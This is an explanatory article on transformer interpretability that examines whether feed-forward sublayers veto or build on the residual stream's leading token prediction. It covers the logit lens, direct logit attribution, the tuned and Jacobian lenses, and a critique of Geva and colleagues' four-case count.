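# Whether Transformer sublayers build on or veto each other's predictions

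## The residual stream and how a prediction is read from it

A Transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its layers run in sequence, each adding its output to a running vector (a list of numbers), and the model computes the probabilities from the final vector. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know whether later layers mostly strengthen the prediction that earlier layers have built up or sometimes push it down. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward layers, one of the two kinds of component in a Transformer, can "veto" a leading candidate. Any test of that idea depends on how the components' outputs combine mathematically.

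### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 sub-word tokens, and a model of Wikipedia text, which has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. Each model looks up one vector for each token in an embedding table. These vectors have 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,024 in the Wikipedia model.

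GPT-type language models are decoders, which means the computation at each position uses only that position and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position of the prefix. This vector starts as the embedding of a single token, and by the top of the network it has to favour a plausible continuation of the whole text.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream is a channel between layers and does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, which makes that output available to later layers.

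Each layer contains two sublayers, attention and feed-forward. The attention sublayer moves information between positions using several heads that run in parallel. For the current position, each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a linear projection of the result to the stream. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately, so it can use information from earlier words only after attention has moved that information to the current position.

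Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update equations for the "pre-norm" arrangement, which the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models share. Write h for the stream as it enters a layer. Then

```
a = Attention(Norm(h))
r = h + a
y = FFN(Norm(r))
o = r + y
```

and o enters the next layer as its h. (Attention also takes in the streams at earlier positions, which the first line leaves out.) The vector a is the attention sublayer's contribution and y is the feed-forward sublayer's. The contribution of the whole layer is a + y, or equally o − h.

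Norm is a normalisation step that keeps the inputs to each sublayer at a steady size. The older form, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both forms act on a copy of the stream, so the stream itself continues unnormalised, and a sublayer can change it only by adding a vector.

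After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix E, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. If e_w is the column for token w, the dot product of e_w with the normalised vector is the logit of w, its raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

```
p(w) = exp(logit of w) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)
```

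The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. If one token's logit is one unit higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

The feed-forward sublayer has a wide hidden layer of neurons, 4,096 of them per layer in the Wikipedia model. Each neuron i has two learned vectors, an input vector k_i and an output vector v_i, both as wide as the stream. Let x = Norm(r) be the normalised copy that the sublayer receives. Leaving out bias terms, the computation is

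```
m_i = f(x · k_i)
y   = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + ... + m_n v_n
```

The dot product x · k_i measures how far the input points along the neuron's input vector. The activation function f turns that number into an activation m_i. ReLU, a common early choice for f, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron's output vector is multiplied by its activation, and the sublayer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors.

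Geva and colleagues interpret this formula as a memory. The input vectors are keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and the output vectors are values, each of which favours certain next tokens. In their illustration, one key responds to prefixes that describe a period of time and end in "a", and the matching value puts most of its weight on "while". Earlier "neural memory" networks used almost the same formula but passed the key scores through a softmax, so the coefficients summed to one and the output was an average of the values. A feed-forward layer has no softmax, so one neuron's activation does not reduce another's. Hundreds of values can enter the sum at full strength, including values that point in opposite directions.

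The effect of one neuron on one token follows directly. The neuron adds m_i v_i to the stream, so before the final normalisation it adds

```
e_w · (m_i v_i) = m_i (e_w · v_i)
```

to the logit of w. Geva and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, call the scaled vector m_i v_i a sub-update and separate the two factors on the right. The product e_w · v_i is a fixed score that the neuron's weights assign to the token, whatever the text. The activation m_i depends on the text but is the same for every token. When the product of the two is positive, the neuron raises the token's logit, and when it is negative, the neuron lowers it. A single value vector will normally have positive scores for some tokens and negative scores for others, so even a ReLU neuron, whose activation is never negative, can lower logits.

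Newer models compute the activation differently but still sum the neurons' contributions. The usual design, SwiGLU, gives each neuron a second input vector u_i. *The Credibility Transformer* (2024) defines the activation as x · u_i multiplied by Swish(x · k_i), where Swish, also called SiLU, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since x · u_i can be positive or negative, the same neuron can raise a token's logit in one text and lower it in another. Swish is also slightly negative for negative inputs, which is another way a neuron's effect can change sign. Researchers often treated Swish as equivalent to ReLU, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out, and this simplification hides that sign change.

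### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Every vector in the residual stream has the same width as the final one, so a researcher can multiply an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition, in which the intermediate vector first goes through the model's own output normalisation and is then multiplied by the output matrix. This produces a full set of logits at a point where the model itself computes none.

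Geva and colleagues use a shorter version that keeps only the winner:

```
top(h) = argmax(h · E)
```

That is, top(h) is the token with the highest logit when E scores the vector h. The definition applies to any vector of the right width, so one can compute top(r), the stream's top prediction just before the feed-forward sublayer; top(o), the top prediction just after it; and top(y), the top prediction from the sublayer's contribution alone. One can also compute top(v_i) for a single neuron.

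This shorthand leaves out the final normalisation, a fairly minor omission. Dividing a vector by a positive number scales all its logits in proportion and cannot change their order. The learned gains can change the order, but they are fixed numbers, so a researcher can multiply them into E beforehand. A learned bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit and must be accounted for separately. The issue hardly arises in the Wikipedia model, which applies no layer normalisation after its feed-forward updates. A more serious issue is the assumption that intermediate layers represent tokens in the same coordinates as the last layer, which Geva and colleagues themselves call naive.

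### Why logits add

Multiplication by a matrix is linear. For the stream on either side of a feed-forward sublayer this means

```
o · E = (r + y) · E = r · E + y · E
```

so the logit of each token after the update is its logit before the update plus whatever the sublayer's contribution gives it. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

| | cat | dog | horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| r · E | 5 | 4 | 1 |
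| y · E | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| o · E | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Here top(r) is "cat", top(y) is "horse" and top(o) is "dog", so the top token after the addition is one that neither vector ranked first. If the sublayer had contributed 0, 3 and 4 instead of −3, 0 and 1, the sums would be 5, 7 and 5. The softmax would return exactly the same probabilities, although no logit would have gone down. Whether a contribution "lowers" a token therefore depends on whether the baseline is zero, the average over the vocabulary, or some rival token, and any claim about suppression has to specify the baseline.

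The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the output of every sublayer. Before normalisation, a token's logit is therefore also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each sublayer, and each sublayer's term can be split further by head or neuron. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution.

Normalisation stands in the way, because the number it divides by depends on the entire vector and so on all the components together. The standard remedy, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains, is to run the model, record the standard deviation that it actually used, and treat that number as a constant. Normalisation then becomes a linear operation, and the model's output on that run does not change. If s is the recorded scale and c_1, c_2 and so on are the components of the final stream,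 the logit of w is

```
(c_1 · e_w + c_2 · e_w + ...) / s
```

once the learned gains have gone into e_w, and apart from any fixed bias. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same device. So do Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, who check the arithmetic by comparing the sum of the terms with the model's own logit.

The split exactly describes a completed run, but it does not predict what the model would do without one of the components, because removing a component would change both s and the input to every later sublayer. Comparisons between layers can also mislead, though less seriously, because the logit lens divides r by the scale of r and o by the scale of o. A token's logit can therefore shift from one reading to the next partly because the residual vector has grown longer. To isolate the effect of y, both must be divided by the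 same scale.

Some recent models depart from this picture. Gemma-4 applies a nonlinear "softcap" to its logits after the output matrix, so the capped logits of a sum are no longer the sum of the capped logits. He and colleagues leave the two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison for that reason. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model series with "hyper-connections", which replace the single stream with several parallel ones. In the general form that *GHC* (2026) describes, there are typically no more than four streams, and a small matrix mixes them at each step. Sublayers in such a model still add their outputs, but an earlier sublayer's contribution may be mixed many times before it reaches the output, and the four update equations above hold only approximately.

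### Refinement and opposition

One expectation that fits this architecture is that the stream contains a prediction from fairly early on, which later sublayers refine. Geva and colleagues hypothesise that the model often settles on its prediction in one of the lower layers and that the layers above adjust it. If sublayers did only this, most of their contributions would promote tokens that already score highly in the stream, or closely related tokens.

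The second expectation is that some sublayers work against what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. Information stays in the stream until a layer deletes it, and far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. They suggest that some neurons and heads do "memory management", freeing space by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. The veto conjecture is more specific because it concerns the leading token, not stored information in general.

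It may seem odd that a network that can only add should be able to delete. But a vector plus its negative is zero, and a single neuron is enough to produce the negative. Let u be a direction of length one, and let t be the amount of u in the stream, with t positive. Take a ReLU neuron whose key is u and whose value is −βu, where β is a positive number. Ignoring gains and mean subtraction, the neuron receives t/s, where s is the scale at its input, and adds −β(t/s)u to the stream. The amount of u afterwards is

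```
t (1 − β/s)
```

If β equals s, the neuron removes u completely. A smaller β weakens u, and a larger one reverses it. If the stream contains no u, the activation is zero and the neuron does nothing. If the sign of the value vector is flipped, the amount of u becomes t(1 + β/s), so the neuron reinforces u. The architecture allows either effect, and only the trained weights determine which one a given neuron has.

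Such deletion also complicates direct logit attribution. Suppose one head writes a vector that favours "cat" and a later head cancels it. Direct logit attribution then gives the first head a large positive contribution to the logit and the second a large negative one, although together they have no net effect on it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines this problem.

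A contribution can also oppose the stream without opposing the leading token, or the reverse. When y · r is negative, the contribution points against the stream as a whole, but it may be removing material that has little effect on the next token, so the leading token's logit may hardly change. A contribution nearly at right angles to the stream can still have a strongly negative dot product with the leading token's column of E, and can lower that token's logit enough for another token to overtake it while leaving most of the stream intact.

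## The experiment that suggested a veto

The veto conjecture comes from a short part of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which Geva and colleagues released as a preprint in 2020 and presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2021. Most of the paper examines which texts activate single neurons and which tokens those neurons' output vectors make more likely. Near the end, the researchers examine how the neurons' outputs combine, first within a feed-forward layer and then across the network.

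All the measurements come from one model, a decoder with 16 layers and 247 million parameters from *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018). Baevski and Auli trained it on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. Its test perplexity was 18.7, meaning its average uncertainty about the next word was equal to a choice among roughly 19 equally likely words. The best earlier result on the same test was 29.2. The model was strong for 2018 but is tiny by the standards of 2026. Its feed-forward layers use plain ReLU neurons, while most current models use gated ones.

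The model uses an "adaptive softmax", which scores common and rare words differently. Baevski and Auli sort the words by frequency into three bands: the 20,000 most common, the next 40,000, and the remaining 200,000 or so. The model first computes probabilities over the most common words plus one placeholder for each rarer band. A rare word's probability is then the probability of its band multiplied by its probability within the band. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that writing the readout as a single multiplication by E simplifies this. The additive arithmetic of the previous section therefore holds exactly when comparing two words in the same band, but only roughly when comparing a common word with a rare one.

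For the aggregation experiments, they randomly sampled 4,000 prefixes from the validation set, which is text held back from training. They had used training text to find what activates each neuron, but here they wanted to know how the model behaves on new text.

### Inside one feed-forward layer

A typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. The number falls towards layer 10, which is also about where the patterns that activate neurons change. According to the graduate students who labelled these patterns for the paper, most neurons below layer 10 respond to surface features such as a particular last word, while more neurons from layer 10 upwards respond to topics.

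With so many neurons active, does one of them usually determine the layer's top prediction? To find out, Geva and colleagues counted the prefixes for which

```
top(v_i) ≠ top(y)   for every neuron i in the layer
```

that is, those where the layer's top token is not the top token of any of its neurons. This was true of at least about 68% of the prefixes in every layer. The test is strict, because the formula covers all 4,096 neurons and not just the active ones. A match with a neuron that contributed nothing to the sum would still count as a match, so the share of prefixes in which an active neuron has the same top token as the layer can only be smaller than the remaining 32%.

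Adding vectors easily produces this outcome. As in the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "horse", a token that no single vector ranks first can have the highest total, even if no logit goes down. The layer also adds a learned bias vector, which can shift the result slightly. Geva and colleagues conclude that a layer's output is usually a composition of many memories, and they found the same pattern when they examined how the layer's output combines with the stream.

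### When the leading token settles

They next measured how early the stream's top token matches the model's final one. With L for the last layer, the test at layer ℓ is

```
top(r at layer ℓ) = top(o at layer L)
```

Roughly a third of predictions already match the model's final output in the bottom few layers. The share grows rapidly from layer 10 onwards, and the researchers infer that most of the "hard" decisions occur before the final layer. They also measured the model's confidence as the probability that the residual stream assigns to the final prediction when read through the output matrix. This probability rises along a similar curve.

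Geva and colleagues say the bottom layers have "determined" the early third of predictions, which may be too strong. A token that matches the final prediction at layer 3 may lose its lead at layer 4, and an early guess can be right by luck. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, give some reason to suspect luck. They examined GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with the "tuned lens", a variant of the logit lens that first passes each layer's vector through a learned linear map. Between 60% and 80% of the early top guesses had changed by the final layer. The remaining 20% to 40% fits the earlier figure of a third fairly well, given the different models and readout.

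The surviving guesses are mostly very common tokens. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens are among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these common guesses later change, while first-layer guesses outside the hundred most frequent tokens change almost every time. Pythia's bottom layers seem to mostly predict words like "the", which are right fairly often because they are so frequent. If the Wikipedia model does the same, much of the third of its final predictions that already appear in the early layers reflects word frequency more than early processing of the text.

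How early a prediction settles also depends on the length of the prefix. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, compared each layer's top token with the final layer's in two 32-layer code models. Agreement was low in the first layers and rose with depth, as in the Wikipedia model, but when the prefix was short, the earlier layers could already predict accurately. The share of predictions that settle early therefore depends partly on how many of the sampled prefixes are short.

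### Four outcomes of a feed-forward update

To see how the prediction changes across layers, Geva and colleagues compared top(r), top(y) and top(o) at each one and sorted each prefix into one of four cases.

| Case | Condition | Effect on the leading token |
|---|---|---|
| residual | top(o) = top(r) and top(o) ≠ top(y) | It stays first, although the contribution ranks another token first |
| agreement | top(o) = top(r) = top(y) | It stays first, and the contribution also ranks it first |
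| ffn (an override) | top(o) = top(y) and top(o) ≠ top(r) | The contribution's top token replaces it |
| composition | top(o) ≠ top(r) and top(o) ≠ top(y) | A third token replaces it |

If the stream and the contribution have the same top token, their sum does too, because the token with the highest logit in both vectors also has the highest logit when they are added. So every composition case involves three different tokens.

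The researchers chart the breakdown by layer and describe it in words, without percentages. In the vast majority of examples, the stream's top token stays the same after the update. These are the residual and agreement cases, and most are residual, meaning that the feed-forward layer's own top token is different. When the stream's top token does change, it rarely changes to the feed-forward layer's top token, so override is less common than composition. The researchers do not say whether agreement or composition is more common.

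A feed-forward layer's top token therefore usually differs from the stream's and usually has no visible effect on which token leads. This fits the paper's general account, in which each layer adjusts the prediction slightly and keeps most of the information already in the stream. The composition cases are exceptions because the leading token changes, and the veto conjecture is an attempt to explain them.

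This count excludes changes made by attention. The vector r already includes the attention sublayer's contribution, so if attention changes the leading token, the count starts from the new token. The four cases therefore describe only what feed-forward layers do to a prediction, and can't show whether those layers change the leading token more or less often than attention does.

The results for the lower half of the network also need more caution than those for the upper half. In another experiment, Geva and colleagues took the text that activated each neuron most strongly and checked whether the word that followed was the top token of the neuron's output vector. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose quickly to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. They suggest that the lower layers may not share the output matrix's coordinates. If so, top(y) in those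 layers may have little to do with any next-token prediction, and we may learn little from a difference between top(y) and top(r).

### The conjecture and the hand check

The researchers found that the new top prediction is usually a third token. To explain this, they suggest that the feed-forward layer may act as "an elimination mechanism to 'veto' the top prediction in the residual", shifting probability to another candidate near the top of the stream's distribution. They call this "a possible conjecture", and they did not design the count to test it.

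The conjecture is that the feed-forward layer pushes the leading token down, and that the token which takes over was already a strong candidate in the stream and wins mainly because the leader has been pushed down. The count establishes neither part, since a layer that raised a third token by enough would also produce a composition case. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues themselves emphasized promotion.

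They looked more closely at 100 random composition cases from the final layer, where no later sublayer can reverse the change, so the new leading token is the model's actual prediction. In 66 of them, the leading token changed to a semantically distant word, such as from "people" to "same". In the other 34, it changed to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier" or from "gastric" to "stomach".

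The split shows that even the last feed-forward layer does more than swap one near-synonym for another. For a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval on the share of distant changes is about 56% to 75%, so distant changes are probably the majority, at least by the researchers' own judgement of what counts as distant. They conclude that feed-forward layers tune predictions "at varying granularity". This claim is weaker than the veto conjecture, and the hand check supports it much better.

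However, a pair of words with unrelated meanings is weak evidence that a layer eliminated one of them. "People" and "same" are unrelated in meaning, but both can easily follow "the". If the stream ranks them first and second, it may be giving similar scores to different kinds of word, and a small contribution could then reverse their order without ruling either out. Related pairs aren't evidence against a veto either. If "later" ranks first in the stream but the correct word is "earlier", a layer that strongly suppressed "later" would produce a related pair.

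Four measurements that Geva and colleagues do not report would help to decide between these readings. The first is the new winner's rank in the stream before the update. The conjecture implies that this rank was high, typically second or third, whereas a much lower rank would suggest that the layer had promoted the new winner. The second is the gap in logits between the old leader and the new one, before and after the update. If the old leader was only slightly ahead before the update, almost any contribution could have displaced it, and "veto" would overstate the layer's effect.

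The paper also doesn't report whether the new top token was the actual next word more often than the old one. A mechanism for eliminating bad candidates ought to raise accuracy where it acts. The experiment had no comparison sample either. One could take the top two tokens in the stream at positions where the last layer left the top token unchanged, and judge how often those two are semantically distant. If about two thirds of these pairs were also distant, the 66 cases would reflect how the model's top candidates usually relate to each other, rather than anything particular to the feed-forward layer.

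### Attempts to repeat the count

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the four-case count on a language model from 2025 or 2026. In the nearest direct repeat, *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied a similar breakdown to Transformers that sort photographs into a fixed set of classes, and added attention as a further case. They found that the early blocks were mostly compositional.

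This shows that composition is not limited to one model of Wikipedia text, but it is weak evidence about vetoes in language models. An image classifier chooses one label from a set much smaller than a language model's vocabulary. Vilas and colleagues also found that the correct class ranks higher and higher as the image passes through the blocks. They report most composition in the early blocks, where the class readout is least informative, so a change in the top-ranked class there may mean very little.

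The closest newer work on language models follows the prediction through individual sublayers, but only on one task. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked five Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024, to count how often a word appears in a list, such as "apple" repeated ten times. Three of them consistently gave a wrong number. For those three, Venkatesh applied the logit lens to the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward sublayer, and noted the highest-ranked number at each point.

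The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "8". In layer 14, the top number was 12 both before and after attention, and the feed-forward sublayer changed it to 8. The correct answer, 10, stayed among the top five tokens from there to the end but never ranked above 8. When the list held ten different words, the feed-forward sublayer in layer 16 brought 10 to the top, and the model answered correctly.

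The larger Llama-3.2-3B comes closer to what the veto conjecture describes. It wrongly answered "14", which was the top number in layers 22 and 23. In layer 24, attention changed the top number from 14 to 8, and the feed-forward sublayer then changed it to 10, the correct answer. Two layers later, another feed-forward sublayer replaced 10 with 14, which stayed on top. Venkatesh describes such sublayers as writing a fixed wrong answer over the right one, which is closer to promoting 14 than to vetoing 10.

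We can't tell from his measurements which it was, or even which of the four cases applies, because he read only the stream at each point, not the feed-forward contribution by itself. The change was an override if the contribution's own top token in layer 26 was "14", and a composition if it was any other token. He also compared only number tokens, so a non-number token could have ranked above all of them at any of these points.

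## What a changed top prediction can and cannot show

When a feed-forward layer replaces the leading token with a third one, Geva and colleagues suspect that the layer has pushed the old leader down. A small example shows how little the change itself establishes. Take three tokens with these logits:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, r · E | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Feed-forward contribution, y · E | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
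| Sum, o · E | 5.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

The residual stream ranks A first, the layer's contribution ranks C first, and their sum ranks B first, so this is a composition case. But the layer raised every logit, including A's, so it seems to have promoted B a bit more than A without vetoing any prediction.

Subtracting the contribution's average, 1.4, from each of its logits leaves −1.2 for A and −0.4 for B. The same event now looks like suppression of A, but by this standard the layer also suppressed B, the new top prediction.

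### Only differences between logits have a fixed meaning

Both descriptions are correct, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. B gains 0.8 relative to A on either baseline.

Researchers have chosen different baselines. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, subtract the average over the whole vocabulary, which gives "centred" logits. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use a weighted average when they compare distributions. Their weights are the model's final probabilities, so rare tokens count for little. If the sum in the example is the final prediction, the contribution looks like this:

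| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +0.2 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Plain average (1.4) | −1.2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Average weighted by final probability (0.94) | −0.74 | +0.06 | +2.06 |
| Token A | 0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |

Centred logits always sum to zero, so unless a layer contributes the same amount to every token, some of its centred logits must be negative. On this baseline, practically every layer "suppresses" something. The plain average also depends on tokens that have no chance of coming next. Suppose the vocabulary held 100 more tokens, all with much lower logits in the stream and all receiving 0 from the layer. The average would drop to 0.04 and A's centred contribution would become +0.16, but the differences between the logits of A, B and C would not change.

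A drop in probability doesn't show that the layer suppressed a prediction either. In the example, A's probability falls from 54% to 32% while B's rises from 45% to 58% and C's from 1% to 10%. Because probabilities sum to one, A's would have fallen even if the layer had only promoted B and C.

### When a leader loses its place

Write r_A for A's logit in the stream and y_A for what the layer adds to it. B finishes ahead of A when r_B + y_B is greater than r_A + y_A, or equivalently when

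```
y_B − y_A > r_A − r_B
```

The left-hand side is how much more the layer adds to B's logit than to A's, and the right-hand side is A's margin over B before the layer. In the example, B gains 0.8 on A, more than the 0.2 margin, so B passes A. C gains 2.8 on A but started 4.0 behind, so it stays behind. To become the top prediction, a token must overtake the leader and finish ahead of every other token.

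This condition suggests a simple reason why compositions outnumber overrides. The contribution's top token often ranks low in the stream and needs a large gain to reach first place, while the stream's runner-up may need only a small one. A layer could therefore easily produce more compositions than overrides without ever singling out the stream's top token.

Some margins are so small that rounding errors can reverse them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models from 2024 and early 2025, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the same questions, varying only the type and number of processors and the batch size. These settings affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. On one question, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know"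 46.64%.

With the same text and weights, the margin between the two words moved by about 0.12 logits, and the top token changed. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the top two tokens is often very small in the reasoning models they tested. A's lead of 0.2 in the worked example is not much larger than the 0.12 shift from rounding.

### Agreement, and why disagreement is normal

In the count by Geva and colleagues, if the stream and the contribution have the same top token, it always remains the top token in the output. If T is that token and w is any other, then r_T ≥ r_w and y_T ≥ y_w, so o_T ≥ o_w.

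This proof works only if logits add, and a bias in the final normalisation prevents that. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied such a bias in GPT-2, where it gives each token a fixed bonus. If a researcher normalises and reads r, y and o separately, adding the readings of r and y counts the bonus twice, while the reading of their sum, o, includes it only once.

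Suppose "the" has a bonus of 1 and "cat" has none. Let r and y both have a scale (standard deviation) of 1, and let each give "cat" 0.9 and "the" 0 before the bonus. Read separately, each vector then puts "the" first, by 1.0 to 0.9. Their sum gives "cat" 1.8 before scaling. If r and y are at right angles, the sum has a scale of about 1.4, so after scaling "cat" has about 1.3 and "the", with its bonus, has 1.0. The output's top token is therefore "cat", even though "the" ranked first for both vectors.

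In such failures, the shared top token can lose only to a token with a smaller bonus, because the scale of a sum is never larger than the sum of the two scales. In GPT-2, the tokens that lose would mostly be common words, because the bonus there favors frequent words. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the bias from GPT-2 small, the divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, it rose only to 0.17.

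RMSNorm has no bias term, so the proof holds for models that use it, as long as nothing nonlinear follows the output matrix. The Wikipedia model has no final normalisation, but its adaptive softmax does not score rare words additively. A common word that ranks first for both vectors could therefore rank below a rare one for their sum.

What about disagreement, which is the usual result in the four-case count? Part of the explanation is the size of the vocabulary. Even closely related signals can fail to pick the same item from a list as long as the Wikipedia model's. *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources* (2010) considers two people who hold noisy copies of one random string and try to produce the same sequence without communicating. If each bit differs with probability ε and both people simply read out their first k bits, they agree with probability

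```
(1 − ε)^k
```

Eighteen bits can identify one of 262,144 items, which is close to the size of the vocabulary. With 90% agreement on each bit, the two people pick the same item only 15% of the time. Other rules can do better, according to *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets* (2012), but their success rate also falls exponentially as k grows. The analogy is loose because language models' predictions concentrate on a few common words, which makes agreement by coincidence more likely than in the puzzle.

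The top tokens can also differ because a layer's contribution is a correction to the stream's prediction and doesn't have to be a complete prediction itself. Suppose the stream's logits for A, B and C are again 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0, and the ideal logits for this text are 5.2, 4.6 and 2.0. A layer that made the perfect correction would contribute 0.2, −0.2 and 1.0. The layer's top token would be C, because C's logit was furthest below its ideal value, but the layer would still increase A's lead over B, its closest rival, from 0.2 to 0.6.

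### What "unrelated" words show

A model's leading candidates are alternative continuations of the same text, so they need not resemble each other in meaning. The 66 semantically distant changes in the hand check are therefore not surprising. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the five leading tokens are "know", "have", "need", "'m" and "'ve". Rounding alone swapped "know" and "have", which a judge might well call distant.

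In a comparison sample of positions where the last layer left the leader in place, the word pairs should match the composition cases in several respects:

- the rival's rank in the stream, since a fifth-ranked token may resemble the leader less than a second-ranked one does;
- the margin between the two tokens;
- how common both words are, because "the" and "of" are hard to call related to anything.

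The same judges should then label both sets without knowing which is which. With 100 pairs in each group and a rate near 66%, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points would not be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points would require nearly 400 pairs per group. Even a clear excess of distant words would show only that the last layer tends to swap one kind of word for another, and it might do so by promoting the new word rather than suppressing the old one.

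### Errors in reading the stream

All this assumes the logits are reliable, but the logit lens's assumption that every layer shares the last layer's coordinates is often false. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the residual stream's coordinates differs more between layers that are further apart, and often changes sharply at the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some tokens, and at most depths its average prediction diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits.

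In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token, the word the model has just read. A change of top token in those layers may only mean that the stream now holds less information about that word. Counting the change as the rejection of a leading candidate would be a mistake, because the input token was probably never a candidate for the next token.

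Normalisation can also change the top token in a model with a final bias. Suppose "cat" has a scaled logit of 2 and no bias, while "the" has a scaled logit of 0.5 and a bias of 1, so "cat" leads by 2 to 1.5. If a layer adds a large vector that contributes nothing to either token's logit but doubles the scale of the stream, normalisation halves both scaled logits and leaves the bias unchanged. "Cat" falls to 1 and "the" to 1.25. The top token has changed although y_the − y_cat is zero, so the margin condition needs an extra term for the change of scale.

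### The tuned lens and its successors

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for the drift. For each layer ℓ they train a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector c_ℓ, and apply them to the stream before the usual readout:

```
TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + c_ℓ)
```

Training adjusts the matrix and the constant so that, on average over many texts, the lens's distribution is as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The matrix translates between the two sets of coordinates. The constant approximates the average contribution of the remaining layers, which the logit lens treats as zero.

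The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, and its predictions had much lower perplexity. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. They erased directions from the residual stream in one layer of Pythia 410M and found that directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

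The choice of lens can greatly change which token appears to rank first in the early layers. The very common words that Gupta and colleagues found there dominate only under the tuned lens. Under the logit lens, most of the early top tokens were outside the 1,000 most common, which they attribute to a failure to decode those layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows it six layers earlier. The difference is not always this large. In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that switching lenses had no significant effect on its results for yes-or-no questions.

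The tuned lens may hide real vetoes, a different drawback from the logit lens's risk of showing vetoes that never happened. It is trained to predict the final output from an earlier layer. If a later layer regularly removes a certain leading token, the translator can learn to remove that token in advance, and the lens will show no veto when the layer acts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models, reports this kind of problem on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, where the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output. The study rates the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

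The same study proposes the Jacobian lens, which isn't trained on the model's predictions. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change in the stream at one layer alters the final stream at the same or a later position. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and the lens decodes J_ℓ h instead of h. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and differ in earlier ones. In the first third of the network, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise.

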